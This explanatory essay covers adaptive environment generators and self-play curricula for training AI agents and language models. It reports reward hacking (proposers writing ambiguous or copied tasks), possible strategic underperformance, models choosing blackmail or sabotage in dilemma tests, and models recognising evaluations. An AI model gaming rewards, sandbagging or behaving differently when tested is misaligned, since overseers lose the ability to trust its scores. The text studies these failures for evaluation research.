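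Jiang and colleagues prove that, with returns judged by the real odds of ice, if an agent's return is within ε of the best on the levels where its regret is largest, it is within ε of the best on every level that can occur in use. Since no driver can see the ice, the best return here is that of a driver who knows those odds. Ordinary training limits only the average loss, which can be small even when losses on rare, heavily iced tracks are large.

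The theorem again describes an equilibrium that training may not reach. It also assumes that the generator gives everything that occurs in use some chance of appearing in training. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if the generator settles entirely on levels like the T-mazes. The method needs a simulator that can return to an exact state. It also requires the developer to know the real odds of the hidden feature, whereas minimax regret was appealing partly because it didn't require that knowledge.

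### One regret bound, two very different agents

Another experiment by Beukman and colleagues shows how little we can learn about an agent's ordinary behaviour from a single bound on regret. An agent chooses one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels it can see which lever is correct, and its choice earns 1 or −1. On the others the answer is hidden, and the choice earns 10 or −10. Guessing on a hidden level earns an average of −9.7, for a regret of 19.7, and no agent can guarantee less. On a visible level, regret can't exceed 2, so an agent can stay within the 19.7 bound even if it always chooses the wrong lever there.

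The PLR⊥ and ReMiDi agents both did as well as possible on levels where the answer was hidden, choosing correctly about once in 64 attempts. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi agent always chose the correct lever, while the PLR⊥ agent's choices were effectively random. Both agents satisfy minimax regret. A certificate that regret never exceeds 19.7 would be true of both, and also of an agent that saw the correct lever and deliberately chose a wrong one every time.

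Chance and the network's starting weights usually determine which of the qualifying agents a training run produces. A developer can distinguish these agents by reporting the largest regret for each group of levels that the agent can tell apart from the others. On the visible levels, that figure would be 0 for the ReMiDi agent, about 1.97 for an agent that guesses, and 2 for one that always avoids the correct lever.

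## Open-ended generators and coverage without a fixed space of environments

Every regret bound so far covers the levels in Θ, which for the cheese maze is a list of layouts on a fixed grid. Other generators have no such list. They change the terrain, the rules or the task itself, and researchers call them *open-ended* because they could in principle keep producing new kinds of environment for as long as they run. One might build the maze with a separate exit, which the cheese maze's Θ leaves out. But without a Θ, it is unclear which levels a bound on the agent's largest regret would cover.

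### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged robots that walk them. It starts with flat ground and one untrained robot, then repeats three steps.

1. It copies courses that their own walkers handle well and changes the obstacles at random. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which rules out hopeless and trivial courses, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it already has.
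2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

On three of the hard courses that POET produced, walkers trained from scratch scored at most 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. A score of 230 counts as solving a course. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because a walker that falls loses 100 points. POET's own walkers scored above 230 on all three courses.

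POET's search was open-ended, but it was limited to a fixed space of levels. Five obstacle properties described every course, each with a maximum, such as nine stairs. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, found that the original stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds. It replaced the five properties with a small neural network that draws the ground and can grow more complex, so that in theory it can draw any terrain. This version was still producing new challenges after 60,000 rounds, although Wang and colleagues expect that obstacle courses of any kind would eventually stop providing new challenges.

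### Language models that write environments

Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad human-made data, can extend environment generation beyond obstacle courses. *OMNI* (2023) uses one to judge which of an unlimited number of possible tasks are interesting enough to learn next, because nobody has managed to write a formula for "interesting". A successor, *OMNI-EPIC*, has the model write the environments as programs.

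A *learned world model* is a neural network that replaces the game's code and predicts what the agent will see next. It could depict places that no programmer has built, but it can also get the physics wrong. If it lets the mouse walk through a wall, the regret calculated there is based on a shortcut that doesn't exist. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from February 2026, keeps the original game engine for this reason. Its system, DiCode, can rearrange the world and adjust its rules but can't invent entirely new mechanics.

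DiCode trains an agent to play the survival game Craftax. After a few hand-made levels, it generates new ones in a cycle.

1. It picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability.
2. A language model reads the parent's description and the agent's success rates, there and in the full game, and describes a new level in words.
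3. The model turns that description into a Python program, which sets the starting map and equipment, the rules of combat and progress, and a goal.
4. The agent plays the program briefly, and DiCode discards it if it crashes.

Each program draws a new map every episode, so a single program provides many levels. The agent spends 20% of its training in the full game and the rest on new and archived programs.

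Reaching a program's goal earns the agent a bonus worth at least twice its recent return in the full game. Without this bonus, the agent ignored the goal and collected the game's easy rewards, such as those for eating. The language model then received a low success rate that didn't show whether the level was too hard or the agent was pursuing something else. Neither the generator nor a human reader can distinguish missing skill from a wrong goal by the success rate alone.

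The researchers tested the agents on 1,024 ordinary Craftax worlds that they had held out from training.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Language model knows nothing about the agent or the parent level | 41.12 |
| Ordinary training, no generated levels | 41.59 |

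The older generators, which could only choose among Craftax's random maps, did not improve on ordinary training, the best of the methods compared with DiCode. DiCode agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, against 15% for the best of the other methods. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, while agents trained with the other methods never did. Changing the world mattered most, but the model also needed feedback on the agent's performance.

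### COvolve's equilibrium over an archive

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, March 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.2 to write both agents and environments as Python programs, alternating between the two.

1. The model writes several variations on an existing policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
2. COvolve runs every policy so far in every environment so far, 100 times each, and records the success rates *m*ᵢⱼ of policy *i* in environment *j*.
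3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the best worst case. The weights *p*ᵢ maximise the minimum over *j* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼ.
4. The model writes several variations on the latest environment, and COvolve adds the one where this mixture does worst.

Suppose an old policy succeeds 100% of the time in environment A and 20% in B, while a newer one succeeds 40% of the time in A and 90% in B. If COvolve uses the old policy in 38% of episodes and the new one in 62%, the mixture succeeds about 63% of the time in both environments. Used alone, the old policy would succeed only 20% of the time in its worse environment, and the new one 40%. This mixture is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the table of success rates.

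The mixture protects against forgetting. In mazes, a simple navigation game and simulated city driving, policies written for the latest environment tended to do worse in earlier ones, while the mixture maintained its performance. Its benefit in other environments is less clear. In three standard mazes, all easier than the generated ones, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time. In a town that the driving policies had never seen, the mixture averaged 0.71 and the latest policy 0.62, but these averages come from only two runs.

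The objective of a mixture of policies is hard to certify. COvolve draws one policy at the start of each episode and uses it throughout, so a 63% success rate could come from one policy that always seeks the cheese and another that always seeks the corner.

COvolve is also less open-ended than "any Python program" suggests. The prompt for the navigation game requires the task to stay the same and forbids keys and doors. The driving prompt keeps the same route and rules out oversized vehicles. Hand-written checks reject unsolvable mazes. Without them, the environment generator would do best by walling in the goal, because it minimises the agent's success rather than maximising regret. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest replacing this objective with minimax regret in future work.

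### What "worst case" can still mean

When programs define the levels, a developer who wants a regret bound has to decide what Θ is.

The space of all environments that a program can express is too large for the largest regret to distinguish good agents from bad ones. It includes a hundred mazes that look identical to the mouse. Each maze rewards a different one of the same hundred squares, and ends as soon as the mouse enters any of them. Any policy must fail at least 99% of the time in at least one of these mazes, so the largest regret is close to 1 for every agent, even an ideal one.

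Θ could instead be defined as the set of environments a particular language model would write. Nobody can list that set, and it changes with the model, the prompt and the archive. When Sygkounas and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4.1 and kept the prompts, the environments became simpler. The meaning of a certificate defined this way would therefore change with each new model. The bound for imperfect generators doesn't help, because its δ measures what a perfect generator could still have found in Θ, and there is no agreed set to search.

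The archive, by contrast, is a definite list of the environments generated so far, and COvolve's guarantee covers only those, because its formula takes the minimum over them. If a mixture of policies succeeds at least 90% of the time in each of ten environments and the language model then writes an eleventh where it always fails, the worst-case success rate drops to zero even though the policies haven't changed. The success rates within the archive are also estimates. A policy with no failures in 100 independent runs could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

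Without a fixed space of environments, claims about an agent's average performance are easier to support than claims about its worst case. A developer could freeze the language model, the prompt and the archive, draw 1,000 new programs independently, and run a fixed agent once in each. If the agent never fails, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate on that generator's output. This doesn't require a list of possible levels. But the bound applies only to the kinds of programs the frozen generator tends to write, which may be very repetitive.

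### Varying the task as well as the level

Θ can be made much larger and still be definable. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) applied regret-based generation to pairs of a grid level and a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". They write the task as a *reward machine*, a diagram of stages in which specified events move the agent to the next stage and reaching the last one earns a reward. The agent receives this diagram as an input. Their system, ATLAS, can edit either the level or the task, for example by moving an object or adding a stage.

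Pairing tasks with levels at random works badly because a task may call for a red door in a level with no doors. Only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable, and agents trained on them solved almost nothing. PLR⊥ and ACCEL gradually filled their stores with solvable pairs, and their agents did far better on both the worst random problems and 150 hand-designed ones. Building tasks only from objects present in the level made 83.4% of pairs solvable, and domain randomisation then caught up with the regret-based methods. Their advantage had therefore come mainly from filtering out impossible pairs. More complicated tasks, with several routes to completion, still lowered PLR⊥'s success on the hand-designed problems by about 35%.

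Pairing tasks with levels helps tell goals apart. In a room with a ball and a square, an agent that always goes to the ball appears to follow instructions if every task is "go to the ball". Changing the task to "go to the square" reveals that it doesn't, even in the same room. Regret over pairs also remains meaningful, because fixed programs sample the tasks and levels, with one to five steps per task and up to six rooms per level. But the tasks can refer only to what the agent faces, carries or sees side by side, so damage it does on its way to the square doesn't count as failure unless someone adds damage to the task vocabulary.

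### What can stand in for coverage

If a developer can't measure the worst case over all environments, the next best evidence might be that the generator has tried many different kinds. This requires a way to tell environments apart, and every available method depends on a choice about which differences count.

The simplest choice is a list of features. Samvelyan describes MADRID, a search for situations that a football-playing agent handles badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores high-regret situations for each cell. A full archive shows that the search has covered ball positions, but not that it has covered features the grid leaves out. In the cheese maze, an archive sorted by the cheese's square would soon expose a corner-seeking mouse, but one sorted by the number of walls could fill up with mazes that all have the cheese in the corner. As with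 ACCEL's edits, someone has to realize that the cheese's position is worth varying.

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure novelty without hand-picked features, because a generator that uses a feature such as roughness to measure novelty will explore only roughness. Enhanced POET compares environments by how the existing walkers rank in them. It runs every walker on a course, clips very high and very low scores, and replaces the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose three walkers have ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground, and the third walks with one leg raised. On a course with stumps, that gait helps, and the ranks reverse to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the walkers rank the same on two courses, the distance is zero, even if the courses look very different.

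The description of an environment now depends on the population of agents. If one mouse seeks cheese and the others seek the corner, moving the cheese changes their ranking, so the maze counts as new. If all of them seek the corner, they all fail, and a filter like POET's would reject the maze as too hard before measuring its novelty. The progress measure in Enhanced POET has the same limitation, since it counts only environments that were neither too hard nor too easy when created and that some agent later solved. A steadily rising count is good evidence that agents keep learning new things, but mazes that would expose a goal shared by every agent may never be counted.

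Language models allow comparisons by meaning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method by Vaibhav Mishra that divides problems into regions using an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and tracks how well generated problems cover those regions. This partition needs no list of features, but what counts as similar depends on the embedding. Moving the cheese might change two digits in a maze program, and the embedding could well place both versions in the same region. Replacing the cheese with a coin might place them in different regions, though a corner-seeking mouse would behave the same in both.

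### Challengers that settle on a few templates

A generator that can write anything may still produce only a narrow range of environments. The best evidence comes from language-model self-play, where a *challenger* sets problems for a *solver* and each adapts to the other. PAIRED's generator narrows in a similar way, but the narrowing is harder to notice in a challenger because it writes free text.

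R-Zero, the system used in both studies below, starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the challenger, writes questions, usually in mathematics, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, and it loses reward for repeating itself. The solver then trains on the questions of medium difficulty. Nothing outside the two models checks whether a question makes sense or what its answer is.

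Dineen and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and found that most of the collapse happened between the first round and the second. With the 8B model, the solver's average accuracy on new questions rose from 0.71 to 0.92, well above the 0.7 limit for training questions, so most questions had become too easy to use. The estimated number of distinct question types stopped changing just as early. A standard measure of word overlap between questions and the share of questions unlike any from earlier rounds both stayed flat throughout, so tracking only those two measures would have missed the collapse.

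The proposed remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, bars the challenger from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, but always allows a few symbols needed for formatting. The barred set changes with every batch, so the challenger can't keep reusing the same phrases. Barring 25% roughly halved the word overlap between questions, raised the effective number of question types by about 15, and increased by about 35% an estimate of how much the questions could teach.

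How much the solvers benefited depended on their size. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 8B solver's average rose from 39.4% to 43.8% with 25% of the vocabulary barred. The 4B solver gained one point with 15% barred and lost almost two with 25%. To check whether the questions themselves were better, the researchers had another model verify the answers and trained a fresh 4B model on the questions that passed. It averaged 41.3% when trained on the dropout questions and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones.

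Dropout moves the challenger away from its usual questions, but not in any particular direction. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses human data to guide the challenger. Before writing each question, the challenger receives zero to five examples from a pool containing 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions. The solver also trains on questions from the pool. On nine benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 53.7 with plain R-Zero, 55.1 with the smaller pool and 56.7 with the larger one. A model trained on the whole collection averaged 56.0.

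Yu and colleagues also found that the variety of word pairs in plain R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then rose again. The recovery was misleading because the questions had become much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs whatever they are about. With human examples, both length and variety stayed stable. The examples also influenced what the solver learned, since data from one subject tended to help most in that subject. Human anchoring therefore widens coverage mainly towards what the people who chose the examples had in mind.

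### What a pass rate hides

Suppose a challenger has settled on 20 templates and a solver passes all 10,000 questions built from them. If we treat the questions as independent draws, the 3/*N* rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate for this challenger's questions. As evidence about other kinds of question, the result is closer to 20 tests than to 10,000. Twenty tests would give a limit of 15% even if the templates were a random sample of all kinds of question, and they are not, because training selected them for their effect on one solver.

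A changing pass rate is hard to interpret too. Much of the jump from 0.71 to 0.92 came from easier questions rather than learning. In DiCode, the average success rate on training levels stayed near 50% even as the agent improved a great deal, because the generator kept matching the levels to the agent's ability. The improvement was visible on DiCode's held-out worlds. Yu and colleagues instead separated learning from question difficulty by giving questions from each stage of training to the same unchanging model.

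Pass rates in self-play can also measure the wrong thing. Dineen and colleagues reward the solver for matching the challenger's stated answer. That answer was correct for 56% to 81% of questions in the first round but for only about 32% to 39% by the last, with or without dropout. In the final round of the 8B runs, a checking model judged 163 of the 510 questions that reached the solver correct without dropout, and 325 of 1,408 with it, so dropout doubled the number of correct questions but lowered their share. On the remaining questions, a solver that aims for the right answer has a lower pass rate than one that aims for the answer the challenger expects.

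## Whether a generator that adapts to the agent can be gamed

A generator that adapts to the agent is part of the training process, so its scores are not independent evidence about the agent. Low regret might mean that the agent has improved, or that one of the programs has found a way to score well without the agent improving. The second can happen in four ways. The generator can exploit its score, or share weights or incentives with an agent. The reference agent can have the same fault as the agent in training. The agent's failures can also steer the generator away from the levels that matter. Ordinary reward-seeking is enough to cause all of these, even if no program intends to deceive.

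### Tasks that only look usefully hard

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) trained one language model both to write short Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict what they would print, as the solver. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, so programs with unpredictable output received the highest reward. The proposer came to write programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on randomised hashing, which can change the order of a set from one run to the next.

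A simple filter prevented this by running each program twice and keeping only those that ran without errors and gave the same output both times. With the filter, accuracy on validation questions rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards, even when the solver was rewarded by checking its answers against the program's output. In a toy language where every program has exactly one output, solvers whose answers were checked this way did not collapse without the filter, which supports the view that ambiguous programs caused the collapse.

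A task can be useless even when its answer can be checked. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had one language model write theorems for another to prove, and the proof checker Lean verified every proof. When the writer's reward depended only on how hard the solver found its theorems, over 80% of them came to have conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the 3,323 target theorems the researchers wanted to prove. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These theorems gave the solver more to train on, but it proved slightly fewer of the targets than when a third, frozen model marked down the writer's convoluted theorems (estimated long-run success rates of 65.5% and 67.1%, respectively).

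The proposer in *CompassPlay* (2026) found a different shortcut, which was to copy the reference theorem in its prompt. Its reward was higher when training on its theorem would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on the reference, and a copy does this easily. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. In the coding experiments, the researchers left the reference problems out of the prompts, so the proposer could not copy them.

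PAIRED scores a level by the gap in performance between an antagonist and the protagonist. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that its inventors once tried it on a simulated robot, with a generator that changed the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. The generator appeared to tell the two agents apart. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap without finding any weakness in the protagonist.

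The evidence is too weak to support the account's heading, which describes the agents as having learned to collude. The researchers never fully worked out how the generator distinguished the agents, and they suggest only as a possibility that the antagonist helped by returning to states the generator could recognise. The account also gives no measurements. The failure doesn't carry over to the maze experiments, because there the generator finishes the level before either agent moves. Dennis and colleagues define regret as a comparison of two agents under the same conditions, and a generator that reacts to each agent separately violates that definition. Fixing the whole sequence of forces in advance would ensure that both agents face the same conditions.

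### When generator and agent share weights or incentives

Nobody seems to have documented a clear case of a model setting itself easy questions to gain reward, though a model that both sets and answers the questions would seem to have a reason to do so. The usual reward rules make the simplest version of this unlikely. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), where the proposer and solver share one set of weights, the proposer gets a reward of 0 if all the solver's answers match or if none do, and 1 otherwise, so it gets no reward for a trivial question.

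A proposer and solver can share weights without sharing rewards, because training normally credits a question only with the proposer's reward. If a developer added the solver's reward to it, the model would do best by proposing questions it nearly always answers the same way. Suppose the proposer earns 1 for each of two questions, and the solver answers each question eight times and earns the fraction of answers that agree with the majority. A question with seven matching answers would earn a total of 1 + 7/8, and one with five would earn 1 + 5/8.

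Pu and colleagues came closer to such a case when they rewarded the solver for agreement among its 16 answers instead of checking whether the answers were correct. Without the filter, the model learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its reward was near the maximum and its accuracy near zero. With the filter, the same shared weights and reward produced 67% accuracy, so shared weights were not enough to cause the collapse.

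The filter had to be strict, though. Letting through 5% of the programs that failed it raised the gap between reward and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on validation questions did not drop until a much larger share of them got through, so a small share was enough to make the training reward misleading without reducing the model's skill.

*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is reassuring, although its results look suspicious at first. It trained a small language model to plan collision-free routes for several agents crossing a grid. After each round, the model read a summary of its failures and chose the mix of maps for the next round. The model cut the largest and hardest maps to 5% of the mix and then to 3% (an equal share would have been 12.5%).

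A model avoiding its weaknesses might do the same. But on a separate benchmark with three agents per puzzle, this model produced valid plans for 32% of the largest maps, compared with 19% for the same model trained on one random mix. With five agents the difference was small, 8% against 7%. The likely explanation for the model's choice of maps is that the largest ones were still too hard to teach it much. It could change only the maps, not the reward or the benchmark, and nothing in its training rewarded it for its choice. Without the fixed benchmark, the researchers could not have told whether the model was pacing its training sensibly or avoiding its weaknesses.

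### A reference with the same fault

PAIRED measures regret against the antagonist, so a level that both agents fail scores zero. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that the protagonist then only has to match the antagonist, and that training stalls if the antagonist stops improving. Their remedy treats whichever agent does better as the reference:

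regret = max(return A, return B) − ½ × (return A + return B)

If the antagonist earns 0.2 and the protagonist 0.8, PAIRED's score is −0.6, while this score is 0.3 and the weaker agent keeps improving. Training with this score and a rule that discourages complex websites when the agents can't handle them clearly beat PAIRED on unfamiliar websites. But if both agents earn nothing, both scores are zero.

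Mead and colleagues documented a shared lack of skill in their key mazes, where neither PAIRED agent learned to use the key. The argument about a shared wrong goal is so far only theoretical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested generators that keep a store of levels, but not PAIRED.

The most detailed measurements of a shared fault come from language models that search for information. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer, and a solver then attempts the question five times. The proposer gets no reward if none of the five attempts matches its answer, the maximum if one does, and less for each further match. It can therefore get a high reward for a wrong answer that the solver sometimes gives too. The solver also trains on the proposer's answers, so it learns to repeat mistakes about the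 same documents.

After training, GPT-6 Astra checked the saved answers against the documents. Over three rounds, the share of comparisons in which proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.3% to 8.8% in a 9-billion-parameter model. The system's own reward rose at the same time.

The researchers then replayed 3,000 saved questions with different solvers doing the scoring. The table gives the share of false agreement.

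| Scoring solver | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, never trained on the documents it scores | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A second agent therefore adds little if it learned from the same material. For example, an antagonist with its own weights is a poor check on a corner-seeking mouse if both trained on corner mazes.

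### Failures that steer the generator away

An agent's results affect which levels it sees next. The table compares four mazes, with eight attempts at each and no discounting. The last column shows the theorem writer's reward in Bailey and colleagues' system, ignoring that system's rule against the easiest tasks.

| Maze | Exact regret | Best return so far minus average | Learnability | 1 − success rate, or 0 if never solved |
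|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, but the mouse can't find the route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese reachable, but the mouse goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse reaches the cheese once in eight attempts | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.11 | 0.875 |

Exact regret separates the impossible maze from the two solvable ones, but someone still has to watch where the mouse goes to find out whether it is unable to reach the cheese or is pursuing something else.

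Designers give unsolved tasks a score of zero to keep unanswerable tasks from dominating the proposer's training, as happened with Pu and colleagues' program proposer, which had no such rule.

But the same rule can let an agent shut down its own curriculum, as Bailey and colleagues documented. When they trained the solver with a different algorithm, its answers became nearly identical across attempts, and it then proved most theorems either every time or never. The theorem writer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the solver ended up no better than if it had trained without generated theorems. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments with keys and chests, the same kind of blind spot let a wrong goal persist. An agent that underperformed strategically would produce the same low scores, and the generator would stop offering it the levels where training might change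 it.

### Training on the test

Passing tests from the generator used in training is weak evidence that an agent has the intended goal, because training continues until the agent fails few of them. Suppose a developer considers a wrong goal and the intended goal equally likely, and an agent with the intended goal would pass 99% of the time. If an agent with a wrong goal would pass its training generator's tests 95% of the time, passing them lowers the probability of a wrong goal only from 50% to 49%. If it would pass an independent test 10% of the time, passing that test lowers the probability to about 9%.

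Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured a similar effect in Anthropic's language models. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then placed each copy in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and recorded how often it took the harmful option.

| Training data | Amount | Harmful choices on the test |
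|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI declines to do harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two kinds of training reached about 1% on the dilemma test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits, although its training data contained no case in which the AI itself faced the dilemma. Its 1% was evidence of something general because the test dilemmas were new to it, whereas the other model had practised on similar ones.

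The released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, though the two models differ in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

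Unfamiliar training data was not enough by itself. The rate of harmful choices rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers also used a fixed set of training data. An adaptive generator might cover more situations and so teach something more general, but a developer would need levels from another source to find out whether it had.

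### What independent checks cost

One option is a *held-out generator*, which the developer never trains the agent against. It can still adapt by searching for weaknesses in the finished agent, whose parameters stay fixed. The main difficulty is making it independent of the training generator, which takes more than separate code. If both use a level program that always puts the cheese in the corner, neither will expose a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. The held-out generator also stops being independent once the developer retrains the agent on the failures it finds.

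Freezing the training generator requires fewer resources but prevents a different problem. It stops the generator from learning to exploit its score, but it also slows progress. When Bailey and colleagues froze their theorem writer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced, and the long-run results were worse than with a writer that kept learning, even one that drifted towards convoluted theorems. A frozen generator is also weaker as a test because the agent has already trained on its output.

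To keep a reference agent independent, the developer has to control what it learns from. In the search experiments of *False Frontiers*, Chen and colleagues split the documents into two groups and trained an extra solver on each, so that neither solver scored questions from its own group. In full training runs, this reduced false agreement to 3.0% in the smaller model and 3.7% in the larger one, and raised average accuracy on seven search benchmarks by more than eight percentage points. In the replay test, extra solvers with half the training budget worked about as well. Asking the original model six more times per question reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%. But the two extra solvers start from the same pretrained model, so they can still share its existing mistakes.

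*Exact solvers*, such as the shortest-path program that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, remove the need for a second learner, whose own goal could be wrong. But someone has to write a solver for each environment, and running it becomes impractical as levels grow. A developer could still run it on a sample of small levels to see how often the practical score misses high regret. If the mouse fails on 40 of 1,000 solvable mazes and the score is near zero on 30 of them, the generator misses three-quarters of the failures. The proportion may differ on larger levels.

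Formal verification similarly guarantees that a computer program meets its written specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) used it to train a model to write code in Rust, and presents it as a training signal that the model can't exploit. But verification doesn't guarantee that the specification is worth meeting, as the convoluted theorems show.

The simplest check is a *frozen test*, a set of levels that the developer fixes in advance and keeps out of training. Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 fresh solvable levels and examine the ones where the agent performs worst. This method works well here because the agent has had no influence on which levels appear. It requires computing time and a way to check that levels are solvable, and it can still miss rare failures.

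Passing a frozen test also becomes weaker evidence when a developer uses the test repeatedly to select agents. If a flawed agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer trains 20 such agents independently and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer therefore needs a new test for the final agent. Further training can undo a good result too. Anthropic acknowledges in its work on automated systems that repair alignment failures that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

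## Whether agents behave in generated tests as they do in use

Even a frozen test supports a claim about use only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use. Language models, unlike a mouse trained on grid mazes, might recognise that they are being tested, because their training text includes a great deal about how people test AI and because other language models now write many of the tests they take. Researchers have therefore begun to measure whether models recognise these tests and whether this changes what they do.

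### How Petri and Bloom test a model

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model, the *auditor*, invents a situation for another, the *target*, and a third, the *judge*, scores the result. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an audit runs.

1. A person gives the auditor a *seed instruction* that specifies the type of audit, for example one that puts the target under pressure to sabotage a competitor.
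2. The auditor makes up a scenario, writes the messages the target receives and defines the tools it can use.
3. When the target uses a tool, perhaps to open a file, no file exists. The auditor writes what the file might contain.
4. The exchange continues for a set number of turns, 30 in these experiments. The auditor can normally return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
5. The judge reads the transcript and rates it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, such as how concerning the target's behaviour was.

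As Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audit tools of the trade*, Petri was built to find scenarios that bring out harmful behaviour. Bloom, a later and related open-source tool, uses a description of one behaviour to estimate how often that behaviour occurs.

A Petri score measures how bad a transcript looks to the judge, and an average score is not a failure rate. Nine transcripts average 2 if eight are harmless and rated 1 and one is alarming and rated 10, or if all nine are slightly odd and rated 2. The judges also disagree somewhat. When Slater and colleagues used a panel of three, agreement on behaviour scores was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They did not check the scores against human judges.

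### Judging conduct instead of measuring regret

Petri's auditor looks for behaviour that the judge will rate as bad, so it doesn't need an estimate of the best possible return, as a regret-seeking generator does. Practical regret scores miss a corner-seeking mouse that never reaches the cheese, but a judge reading a record of the mouse's moves could see that it walked past the cheese and stopped in the corner.

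The disadvantage is that a low score is ambiguous. Zero regret means no policy could have done better on that level, whereas a rating of 1 means only that the judge noticed nothing wrong. The target may have behaved well, the auditor may have written a weak scenario, or the judge may have missed a false statement in a long transcript.

Petri also has no defined level space. Its scenarios are whatever the auditor writes from the seeds it is given, so, as with other open-ended generators, there is no set of levels over which to state a worst case. Neither tool trains the target, so there is no equilibrium on which to base a guarantee either.

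### Noticing a test and saying so

A target may also get a low score because it recognised the test. A model can notice a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour, so whether it notices, whether it says so and whether it behaves differently need to be measured separately.

The easiest evidence to count is how often models say they suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has since found a much higher rate. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking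 behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

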